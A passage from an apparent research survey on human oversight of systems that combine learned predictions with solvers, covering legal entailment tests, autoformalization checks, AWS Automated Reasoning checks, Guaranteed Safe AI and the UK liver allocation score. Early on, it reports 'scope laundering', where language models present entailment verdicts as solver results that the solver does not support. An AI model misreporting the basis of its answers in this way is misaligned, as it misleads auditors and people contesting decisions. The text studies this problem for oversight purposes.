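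People also find it hard to tell entailed claims from neutral ones. Two annotators following the strict definitions agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about this distinction.

Wang and colleagues then tested five language models in several ways. In plain classification, the model read the English and gave a label. In the formal versions, it first translated the passage and the claim into logic. The Z3 solver then classified the formulas, and separately the researchers told the same model to classify them by running the solver. The table shows accuracy against the strict labels. The last column is the share of solver programs that still didn't work after three repair attempts.

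| Model | Plain classification | Model's answer from the formulas | Z3's answer | Unusable programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Answering "neutral" every time would score 48%. The paper's main claim is that formal reasoning by the language model works best, but plain classification was slightly better for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Unusable programs account for part of Z3's low scores.

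Much of the rest reflects Z3's stricter test for entailment. In plain classification, the models mislabelled neutral claims as entailed in 12% to 30% of all examples, compared with 1% to 13% with Z3. The opposite error, labelling an entailed claim neutral, was more common with Z3, at 5% to 27% compared with 1% to 10% without it. If a formalisation leaves out a needed assumption, Z3 reports that the claim doesn't follow, while a language model often supplies the assumption without mentioning it. A "neutral" verdict is useful to someone reviewing a refusal of benefits or a claim for breach of contract because it shows that the text alone doesn't settle the matter.

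Every model also reported results that the solver did not support. Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for cases where the model reports "entailed" or "contradicted" as if from the solver, but Z3 returns "neutral" when run on the formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen with its invalid inputs excluded. In such a system the language model makes the decision, so there is no solver layer even though the log contains formulas. Claude's answers were more accurate than Z3's on the same formulas, presumably because the model compensated for flaws in its own translation, but in those cases the formulas don't explain the answer. An auditor can find the mismatches by saving the formulas and rerunning the solver.

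Wang and colleagues suggest using Z3's "neutral" verdicts to direct a lawyer's attention. For each one, software could search for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict and ask the lawyer whether to accept them. In the example about purposes, it would ask only whether the agreement states every disclosed purpose. The assumption would then be recorded as part of the basis for the decision, with a named person responsible for it. They have not tested the idea. Their dataset is small and comes from one type of contract, and they had to correct some of the formalisations by hand.

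### Checking a translation

The easiest check is whether the solver returns the expected verdict, but many wrong translations pass it. Suppose a rule gives priority to patients over 65, and the model writes "under 65". If the solver checks whether any patient could qualify, it returns yes for both versions. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that a check using only the solver's yes-or-no verdict can't do better than chance at telling a correct translation from a wrong one with the same verdict. As with planning files, specific test cases do better. Testing the case of a 70-year-old patient would reveal the error, because the reversed rule denies that patient priority.

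When a trusted formalisation exists, a solver can compare it with the new one. It looks for a situation in which one is true and the other is false, and if there is none, the two are equivalent. Singh and colleagues used this method to label thousands of translations, then trained a language model to recognise wrong ones without the reference. They measured the chance that a correct translation scores higher than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. Their model reached 0.961, or 0.955 after they removed test problems whose text also appeared in training. A check of whether five translations agreed scored 0.863. These scores measure agreement with a reference that somebody wrote, so a translation that repeated an error in the reference would count as correct.

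Most legal texts have no reference formalisation to check a translation against. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) therefore uses a round trip to check translations. A language model translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formalisations are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model tries to identify which step changed the meaning, and the system repairs that step.

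They tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before repair, between 45% and 67% of rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. With repair, between 79% and 86% did. GPT-5.2 nearly always attributed failures to the first translation, and when Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's errors instead, 91% of traffic rules and 95% of wildlife rules passed. The rules that no method repaired often contained exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on something else, all of which are common in law.

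A pass is evidence of a faithful translation, but not proof. For example, the first translation of the earlier hospital policy might drop the bed reserved for emergencies. The back-translated English would also omit it, the second translation would match the first, and the rule would pass. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language tool to compare the original rules with the back-translated English. After repair, the tool reported a contradiction or an unrelated meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the round trip as for rules that passed.

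Repair could make two formalisations agree without making them right, but the results don't suggest this happened much. Across both models and both areas of law, the tool flagged about 15% of passing rules both before and after repair. However, the tool is unreliable on legal language, and the human check was small. One author read 25 formalisations without knowing which had passed, and found a minor error in 1 of the 14 that passed and 3 of the 11 that failed.

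A shorter check stops after the translation back into English. The survey *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes this direction as the easier one. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks specifications this way. A specification states what a program or theorem must guarantee. In the paper's example, a program should sort a list, but if the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The tool has one model describe the specification in English without seeing the original request, because a model that had already read "sort a list" might say the specification requires sorting even if it doesn't. Another model then compares the description with the request.

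Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. They scored it by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. The tool scored 88% to 93%, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both texts at once. When that single model was given claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and typical errors, its score rose to between 83% and 89%.

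Most of claimcheck's advantage came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, it rejected 88.4% of the faulty specifications, compared with 95.9% for the informed single model. In a medical or legal system, missing more faults could be worse than raising more false alarms. The extra step lost nearly all its benefit when a stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was the judge, with a version of claimcheck scoring within a point of the informed single call in every language. All the specifications were short, and in two of the languages more than 80% of the faulty statements were simple negations of the correct ones, which are easy to spot.

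Evidence on back-translation is mixed. In one of Singh and colleagues' tests, a version of it scored only 0.578, close to guessing. The two studies used different models and different kinds of error, so their results don't give a general ranking. An organisation that relies on such a check should test it on its own rules by deliberately introducing the kinds of error that would matter most, such as a missing exception.

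### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, which combine several of these ideas to compare a chatbot's answers with an organisation's written policy. AWS claimed up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

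*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules. The customer's experts can read these rules in structured English, and test and correct them before anyone uses them. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. By default, the system continues only if all three translations agree. A solver then reports "valid" if the conclusion must be true under the policy, "invalid" if it must be false, and "satisfiable" if it could be either.

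Their example shows where a solver is useful. A park charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. They can cover up to half the charge with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value and are sold in multiples of five, but using credits reduces the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to everything the visitor spends. A chatbot wrongly tells a visitor over 65 that $35.40 isn't enough in the low season. Without credits, the visitor would pay $22.50 plus the $10 fee, or $35.75 with tax. With credits, the charge before tax rises to about $38.13, but the visitor can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.13 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The solver found this combination, while two older Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer.

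In the company's own test, the service checked 1,689 answers, of which 1,131 were valid. It approved 169 of the valid answers and 10 of the others. An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%, which is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A system that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. The service failed to approve 85% of the valid answers, and only 42.4% of its decisions were correct. About 1 in 18 of its approvals was wrong. For a panel of three language models that judged the answers without a solver, the figure was about 1 in 13, but the panel approved more than twice as many valid answers.

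This caution may suit a company that wants very few wrong approvals and can send everything else to a person. But someone who reads "99% accuracy" would probably expect the service to recognise most correct answers. With a single translation, the service approved 317 valid answers and 27 invalid ones. Requiring three matching translations removed 17 of the wrong approvals, but also 148 of the correct ones.

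AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes other limits. A "valid" result covers only what the policy's variables can express. The statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might count as valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The service also returns its findings without blocking anything, and the customer's software determines what happens next. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy, and introduces new tools for improving the policy.

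The division of labour still helps reviewers because experts can study the policy rules once and reuse them for every question. But experts don't review the translation of each new question and answer, and comparing the output of three models won't reveal an error that all three make.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious use of formal proof. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate proving that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

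For a system that controls drug doses, the world model would describe how doses change a patient's condition, and the specification might require blood pressure to stay within a certain range. The proof would cover every situation the model describes, including ones nobody had tested. Reviewers could concentrate on the model and the specification instead of a network's weights. That would greatly improve oversight, especially if many experts had examined the specification and it stayed in use for years.

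Kim and colleagues identify a possible gap in the proposal if language models write the formal parts, because people can't easily verify independently that a specification matches the ordinary language it was translated from. If the specification leaves out kidney damage, a proof that blood pressure stays in range doesn't rule it out. Kim and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend beyond logic problems.

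The world model may be even harder to check, because a reviewer often has no text to compare it with and has to compare it with the world itself. The robot filters described earlier came with safety proofs, but the robots still had collisions, and there is far more to describe in a hospital ward or a power grid than on a tabletop.

The translation checks published in 2026 work at a much smaller scale. Amster and colleagues tested single specifications and theorem statements, and say their measurements don't cover texts too long to read in one pass. Amrollahi and colleagues translated each statute rule without the definitions and exceptions in other sections, and advise against using the results in safety-critical systems unless a formal-methods expert has reviewed them. A specification for a powerful AI system would also need such cross-references, and an error in any of them could leave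 the certificate valid for the wrong requirement.

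## Whether people can catch and correct errors more easily

The last premise of the argument is that a reviewer who has the rule and the inputs can find and correct bad decisions. Since this is a claim about people, experiments can test it. "Easier to oversee" covers four abilities that researchers can measure separately:

1. Predicting: the reviewer says what the system will decide before seeing its output.
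2. Spotting: the reviewer notices that a decision is wrong.
3. Correcting: the reviewer replaces it with a better one.
4. Contesting: someone affected by the decision names the fact, prediction or rule that should have been different, and gives reasons.

A person can predict a solver's decision without being able to spot an error in its inputs. A doctor who sees that three patients are predicted to gain 6, 4 and 3 years, and knows that two beds are free, can predict exactly which patients will get them. But that won't help the doctor notice if the 3 should have been a 5.

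There appears to be no published experiment in which people review both a solver layer and an end-to-end network that does the same job. The closest evidence comes from studies of visible formulas, rules written in logic, and schedules with explanations.

### A visible formula and its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The simpler version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another version used eight features and made nearly the same predictions. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, but everyone saw the same apartments and all eight features of each.

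In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output. Near the end, participants saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the large mistake |
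|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The numbers in the formula probably distracted people from the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight features and their weights did worst at predicting the model's output. On ordinary apartments, people followed the advice of a clear two-feature model no more closely than that of a hidden eight-feature one, although following it would have made them more accurate.

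The participants were members of the public using one linear formula, and doctors or judges might do better. But in one respect the task was easier than reviewing a solver layer, because participants could see that the apartment had three bathrooms, whereas the hospital's file shows an estimate of 3 years without the facts behind it.

The study also contains some evidence in favour of readable rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the misleading apartments because they had read the formula and seen how much an extra bathroom raised its predicted price. Readability helped them find the model's weakness in advance, though it didn't help participants judging one apartment at a time. A solver's rule may likewise be more useful for auditing a system before deployment than for monitoring individual decisions. For monitoring, the third and fourth experiments suggest two simple measures: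 doctors could rank the patients before seeing the predictions, and software could flag unusual cases.

### Rules written in logic

Most solver problems are harder to read than a price formula. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules used signal temporal logic, which expresses requirements such as "always stay away from this square" or "reach the flag by this time". Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rules.

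On average, people got 45% right. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People were right more than half the time about valid rule sets, but less than half the time about those that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The hospital planning file that omitted the requirement for a clean bed would pass that kind of check, because it still permits cleaning the bed first.

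Neither translating the symbols into English nor showing the rules as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, although people tended to prefer the English. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

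The participants were new to the task, and someone who had worked with the same rules for years would probably do better. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example plans alongside the rules. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) has users judge example behaviours instead of reading formulas. Each judgement eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it. The paper's worked example uses a simulated user, so it doesn't show how often real people would judge the examples correctly.

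### Explained schedules and plans

The most encouraging result comes from people doing their own jobs. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for dispatchers who have to change a schedule when a worker falls ill or equipment breaks down. The tool shows whether a proposed change would improve the schedule, and why. In one example, two workers share three jobs, and each worker's load is the average of working time and distance travelled. The first has a load of 88 and the second 43. Giving one of the first worker's jobs to the second, who is already going to the same place, lowers the highest load to 73.

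In one study, 28 employees of a software company solved problems faster and more accurately with a scheduling tool that provides explanations and automatic checks than with conventional manual methods. This is evidence that an optimiser that explains its results can help people correct decisions, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the checks. The tool also takes job times as given, so if a learned model underestimated how long a job would take, the tool would explain the resulting bad schedule just as clearly.

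Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, isolated the explanations by comparing the same planning tool with and without them. Users could ask why a plan did not do something, and the tool listed the goals they would have to give up to include it. In a delivery problem, for example, it could answer that sending the blue truck to the café meant either leaving package 3 undelivered or carrying packages 2 and 3 on different trucks. Eifler and Hoffmann call the results encouraging, but their participants were six planning researchers who already knew the method, and the task was to find a high-scoring plan rather than detect a faulty one.

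Other studies measure what people like or believe they understand. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 people compared explanations of meeting schedules and tended to prefer the shorter ones. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) describes a system that explains recommended degree plans to students, but its user study is only planned.

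Self-reported understanding can be misleading. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who had received no explanation of a forecasting model reported understanding it best. In a hiring experiment in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), 376 of the 961 people who received an algorithm's recommendations wrongly answered a question about how their algorithm worked.

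The alternatives to solver layers have similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. People who saw a long list of the agent's steps with summaries missed small errors that had large effects. A solver layer could therefore still be better than a long list of steps, even if people often misread its rules.

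### The smallest change that would alter a decision

Someone who wants to contest a decision usually needs to know what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a case that would make another decision best.

Let x₀ be the original case, φ(x) the numbers that the network predicts for a case x, y₀ the solver's original decision and y′ the alternative that someone asks about. The explanation is the case x that is closest to x₀, by some chosen measure of distance, and meets one of two conditions from Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*. For a solver that maximises a total, they are:

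- Relative explanation: φ(x)ᵀy′ ≥ φ(x)ᵀy₀, so the alternative is at least as good as the original decision.
- Absolute explanation: φ(x)ᵀy′ ≥ φ(x)ᵀy for every feasible y, so the alternative is at least as good as every other decision.

Suppose someone asks what change would have given the two beds to B and C instead of A and B. If C's predicted gain were 6 instead of 3, B and C would total 10 years, the same as A and B. This is a relative explanation, but the solver still wouldn't choose B and C, because A and C would total 12. If A's gain were 3 instead of 6, B and C would tie with A and B for the highest total, 7, so this is an absolute explanation.

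C's family would more likely ask what would have given C the bed that went to B. One way to answer is to change the solver's inputs directly, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) does for electricity systems. C would have received the bed with a predicted gain above 4 years. This shows the family which number to dispute, but not why C's predicted gain was 3 years.

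To find that out, the search has to go back through the network to C's medical record. Suppose the network subtracts 0.1 years for each year of age and adds 1 year for private insurance, and that C is 70 and has no private insurance. C would tie with B at age 60, or at age 70 with private insurance. The insurance result shows that the decision depends partly on insurance, which doesn't appear in the solver's problem.

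However, the search might return only the answer about age. The result depends on how the distance measure weighs ten years of age against a change in insurance, and a vendor could choose a measure that makes insurance unlikely to appear. A reviewer can address this by asking for several counterfactuals, including one that holds age and diagnosis fixed.

Forel and colleagues developed their method for systems that look up past cases. The predictor gives more weight to past days that resemble today, and the solver picks the decision with the lowest average cost over those days. They tested it on routes through central Los Angeles, using 1,000 past observations. The system recommended a northern route at midday, and they looked for conditions under which a southern route would have been better. Changing only the time of day, from midday to early morning, was enough to make the southern route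 optimal, with the same weather, day and month. The search took 43 seconds for a relative explanation and 63 seconds for an absolute one.

Forel and colleagues prove that no explanation exists if the alternative would have cost at least as much as the chosen decision in every past observation. This is useful to know in an appeal because it means no change to the case would have made this system prefer the alternative. It could also mean that the past data lack the kind of case that would have favoured the alternative.

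Finding an explanation is harder when decisions are yes-or-no and the constraints can change too. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) reports that finding the best one took a few hours for problems with up to 40 items. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a resident who asks why no facility opened in their district and learns that one would have opened if the population had been 10% higher.

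Another approach leaves the case unchanged and adds the person's request to the problem. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) requires a solution that grants the request and beats the original, then identifies the constraints that make this impossible. In the hospital example, the solver would look for an allocation that includes C and gains more than 10 years. No such allocation exists, because the best one with C gains 9. The method usually takes less than a minute. *Why Not?* (2026) uses minimal sets of conflicting constraints to build similar explanations for satellite schedules, so that they match the solver's actual problem. Like a certificate, such an explanation doesn't show whether the value of 3 for C was right.

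### When the input is an image

A search through the network can fail badly on images. *CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) showed this on the Warcraft task, in which a network predicts terrain costs from a map and a solver finds the lowest-cost path. The search was for the smallest change to the map that would make the solver choose a different path.

A direct search over the pixels found changes that a person can't see, and the researchers had to magnify the differences ten times to display them. The altered map had the same forests, rocks and water as the original, but the network predicted different costs and the solver chose a different path. This is an adversarial example, a tiny alteration that changes a network's output. It shows that the decision is fragile, but doesn't give a reviewer an understandable reason for the decision.

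Their remedy uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and redraw it from them. A Warcraft map contains 27,648 colour values, and the autoencoder reduces these to 64 numbers. CF-OPT searches by changing those 64 numbers:

1. The autoencoder draws a map from the current numbers.
2. The original network predicts the costs, and the solver finds the cheapest path.
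3. The program adjusts the 64 numbers to bring the requested path closer to being the cheapest, while keeping the map similar to the original.
4. It repeats these steps until the requested path is the cheapest and further changes bring little improvement.

A penalty keeps the 64 numbers in the range typical of real maps. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to preserve the predicted costs when it redraws a map, since otherwise the redrawing itself could change the path. The resulting explanations show visible changes in the terrain.

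The researchers redrew each altered map with a second autoencoder to check that it was not just a better-hidden adversarial example. Redrawing tends to remove adversarial changes, so the path those changes were meant to justify stops being a good one. Across 40 explanations of each kind, this test distinguished the direct search from CF-OPT better than comparing the images did. The tests didn't include people, so they don't show whether a reviewer would learn anything from the redrawn maps. The method also requires inputs that vary continuously, which rules out yes-or-no entries in a medical record.

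Showing reviewers only plausible changes also risks hiding part of the basis for a decision. If an invisible change to an image would have altered the decision, the decision depends partly on whatever that change affected. A medical network might rely on a faint mark left by one type of X-ray machine, and an autoencoder that doesn't reproduce the mark would keep the search from finding it. An auditor should therefore run both searches, using the direct one to measure fragility and the restricted one to look for reasons that people can discuss.

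Even understandable counterfactuals may not help people find faults. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes in a simulated highway task and explained which earlier actions would have prevented them. People rated these explanations above the alternatives on every measure, but the explanations didn't help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an experiment with 236 people, reports benefits from counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single one. However, greater trust helps only when the system is right. Neither study involved a solver layer.

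### Checking the reasons given for a benefits decision

People who are denied benefits often see only a letter from the agency. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's system checks such letters for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, but doesn't make the decisions. OpenAI's o1 model translates the regulations into logic once and the agency's explanation in each case. A solver then checks whether the regulations, the explanation, the facts of the case and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules with their section numbers, which an applicant could cite in an appeal.

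One of the researchers' cases concerns a man in San Diego who lived alone. The county ended his benefits because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $2,678.41, which was above the $2,082 limit. The solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

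They tested 50 cases from public hearing records in this way, each with its original outcome and with the outcome reversed. The system classified every case correctly for income, residency, citizenship and resources, and 90% correctly for student status. It was less precise about which rules were in conflict, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

Reversing the outcome creates an obvious contradiction, because a letter that says someone earns too much can't justify approving them. Real letters are more likely to contain a wrong figure, overlook an exemption or give a vague reason. Each test case also depended on a single rule, so the test shows little about how the system would handle those errors.

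An explanation can also be consistent with the rules without justifying the decision. Suppose a county's letter gave living alone as the only reason for ending someone's benefits. Living alone is not a valid reason, but the solver might find no contradiction unless the translated rules also stated when a person must be approved. A stricter check would test whether the outcome follows from the law and the facts.

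The San Diego case shows that the check can also leave out the question that decides a case. At his hearing, the man didn't dispute the amounts. He said someone had told him that his unemployment benefits wouldn't count as income. Without them, his income would have been well under the limit. The hearing decision went against him because the regulations do count such benefits. The income rule in the solver's example takes total income as given, so the solver confirmed only that $2,678.41 is more than $2,082, which neither side had questioned.

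Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say that their system doesn't capture discretion or every exception, and that mistakes in extracting facts from a letter can carry over into the result. They propose that agencies use it before sending letters, and that lawyers and oversight bodies use it afterwards. Catching a contradictory letter before it goes out would be worthwhile even if the system missed subtler faults. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla haven't tested whether the system would help applicants or their lawyers contest decisions more successfully.

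## Published formulas fed by learned scores in medicine and credit

Hospitals and lenders have long used systems in which a simple final rule acts on a statistical score. Most of these scores come from regression rather than a neural network, so a person can look up the weight given to each feature. Unlike experiments on solver layers, these systems can show who notices a fault after deployment, how long it takes, and whether the readable rule helped. If reviewers miss a wrong score when they can read the weights behind it, they will probably do no better when the score comes from a neural network.

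### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that matches donated organs to patients in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. Until then, it offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. Under the new scheme, whenever a liver becomes available from a donor who has died of a brain injury, a computer ranks most adults on the national waiting list by their Transplant Benefit Score. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if their centre declines it, the offer goes to the next patient. Local doctors still decide who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

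The solver's rule is very easy to read. If sᵢ is patient i's score, and xᵢ is 1 for the patient who gets the offer and 0 for everyone else, the solver maximises Σsᵢxᵢ subject to Σxᵢ ≤ 1. The difficult part is the score, which depends on 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the score as a patient's predicted five-year survival after a transplant from that donor, minus predicted five-year survival on the waiting list. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) writes each of the two predictions as

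Σ S₀(t)^exp(β·(x − μ)), summed from t = 1 to t = T.

Here S₀(t) is the chance that a reference patient is still alive at time t, x is the actual patient's data, μ is the reference patient's data, β is the list of weights, and T is the end of the five years. For the reference patient, the exponent is 1. If another patient's risk is twice as high, the exponent is 2, so a 0.8 chance of surviving to a given day becomes 0.8² = 0.64. Adding up these chances for every day in the window gives the expected number of days alive within it. There are four such formulas because patients with liver cancer have their own pair.

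### Fewer deaths, and longer waits for younger patients

Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients survived longer after joining the list. Survival after a transplant did not get worse.

The improvement is less clear in later figures. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, between 10% and 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The scheme also introduced the score and replaced regional lists with a national one at the same time, so the early fall can't all be attributed to the score.

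BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than people over 60, and that the gap between younger and older patients had since grown to 156 days. In the scheme's first full year, 55% of listed patients in their sixties received a liver from a brain-dead donor, compared with 39% of those in their thirties and 38% of those in their forties. The rate was higher among patients under 30, at about half.

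Because of the five-year window, a score based on life gained can favour an older patient over a younger one who would gain more years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a liver transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The real gains are 37 years and 14 years. If nothing after the fifth year counts, the gains become 5 − 3 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

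Modelling with data from patients assessed in Edinburgh shows the same pattern. The figures are medians in days, and the maximum possible value for survival is about 1,826.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two groups were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease. Their predicted survival after a transplant is almost the same, so nearly all the difference in their scores comes from the waiting-list prediction. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this defeats much of the scheme's purpose. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the five-year window makes the benefit look much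 the same for most groups. The score is labelled "benefit", but it is closer to a measure of need, since it mostly reflects how soon a patient would die without a transplant.

The designers chose five years because their training data went no further. That choice had more influence on who got a liver than many of the 28 inputs.

### Who noticed the window

In official feedback quoted by Narayanan and colleagues, a patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that capping survival at five years "diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group could see this from the score's definition alone, so a plain statement of what the score measured did help people find the fault early. The scheme still went ahead with the cap, and a 2022 update kept it.

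Narayanan and colleagues describe a 2023 Financial Times investigation about Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. There was no appeals process, and doctors could not override the score. She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. By entering different values, she could see how much age affected the score.

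The calculator let Meredith produce her own counterfactual explanations because she could run the formula, which was much more useful to her than reading it would have been. But she had no way to use the evidence it gave her, since nobody had the authority to reconsider her place in the ranking.

### A prediction that cancer prolongs life

The second fault, which was harder to see, affected patients with liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) noted in a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, that the score had rarely led to offers for these patients during its first three years. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

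To find out why, Attia and colleagues calculated scores for simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then gave the same patients cancer and recalculated. Adding a small cancer roughly doubled predicted survival without a transplant (relative effect 2.08), as did adding several cancers (2.07). Adding a large one had a smaller effect (1.49). Because the score subtracts predicted survival without a transplant, a patient who developed cancer became less likely to get an offer.

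Regression models are supposed to make such absurdities easy to spot. Narayanan and colleagues recall a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had previously sent them straight to intensive care. In a single regression, asthma has its own weight, and a doctor who reads the list of weights can see that it has the wrong sign. The liver score has no weight for cancer. Instead, it uses a separate set of formulas for patients with cancer, and each set can look sensible on its own, so the fault appears only when someone runs the same patient through both.

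The methods paper shows that the data behind the cancer formulas were weak. The original waiting-list model for patients without cancer used 3,859 complete records, but the one for patients with cancer used only 660, because hospitals did not fully report tumour details until 2009. Most patients had received a transplant, died or left the list within two years, so there was little evidence about the last three years of the five-year window. Patients who got transplants also left the data, often when their risk of dying was high, which makes survival on the list look better than it was. The statisticians tried to correct for this by giving some records more weight.

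NHS Blood and Transplant had noticed the lack of offers before the letter appeared. The committee monitoring the scheme raised the concern, and in November 2019 the organisation agreed to set up a working unit to examine new estimates. The first sign of the fault thus came from counting who got offers, and the published formula became useful later, when researchers looked for the cause.

### How one technical choice moved the livers

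The working unit ran 14 simulations of a year's allocation, with 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations. In the accompanying results paper, NHS Blood and Transplant reports that the survival curve in each waiting-list model changed a great deal depending on which registration year the statisticians chose as the baseline. The original scheme had used the earliest year, which was 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer, and treated everyone who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in that year.

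Patients with cancer made up 21% of the simulated waiting list. The table shows how often one of them ranked first for a liver.

| Data and baseline | Cancer patient ranked first | Deaths or removals | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, earliest year | 5% | 49 | 4,086 |
| Original data, latest year | 5% | 49 | 4,067 |
| Newer data, earliest year | 3% | 51 | 4,131 |
| Newer data, latest year | 21% | 45 | 3,740 |
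| Recommended version | 15% | 48 | 3,886 |

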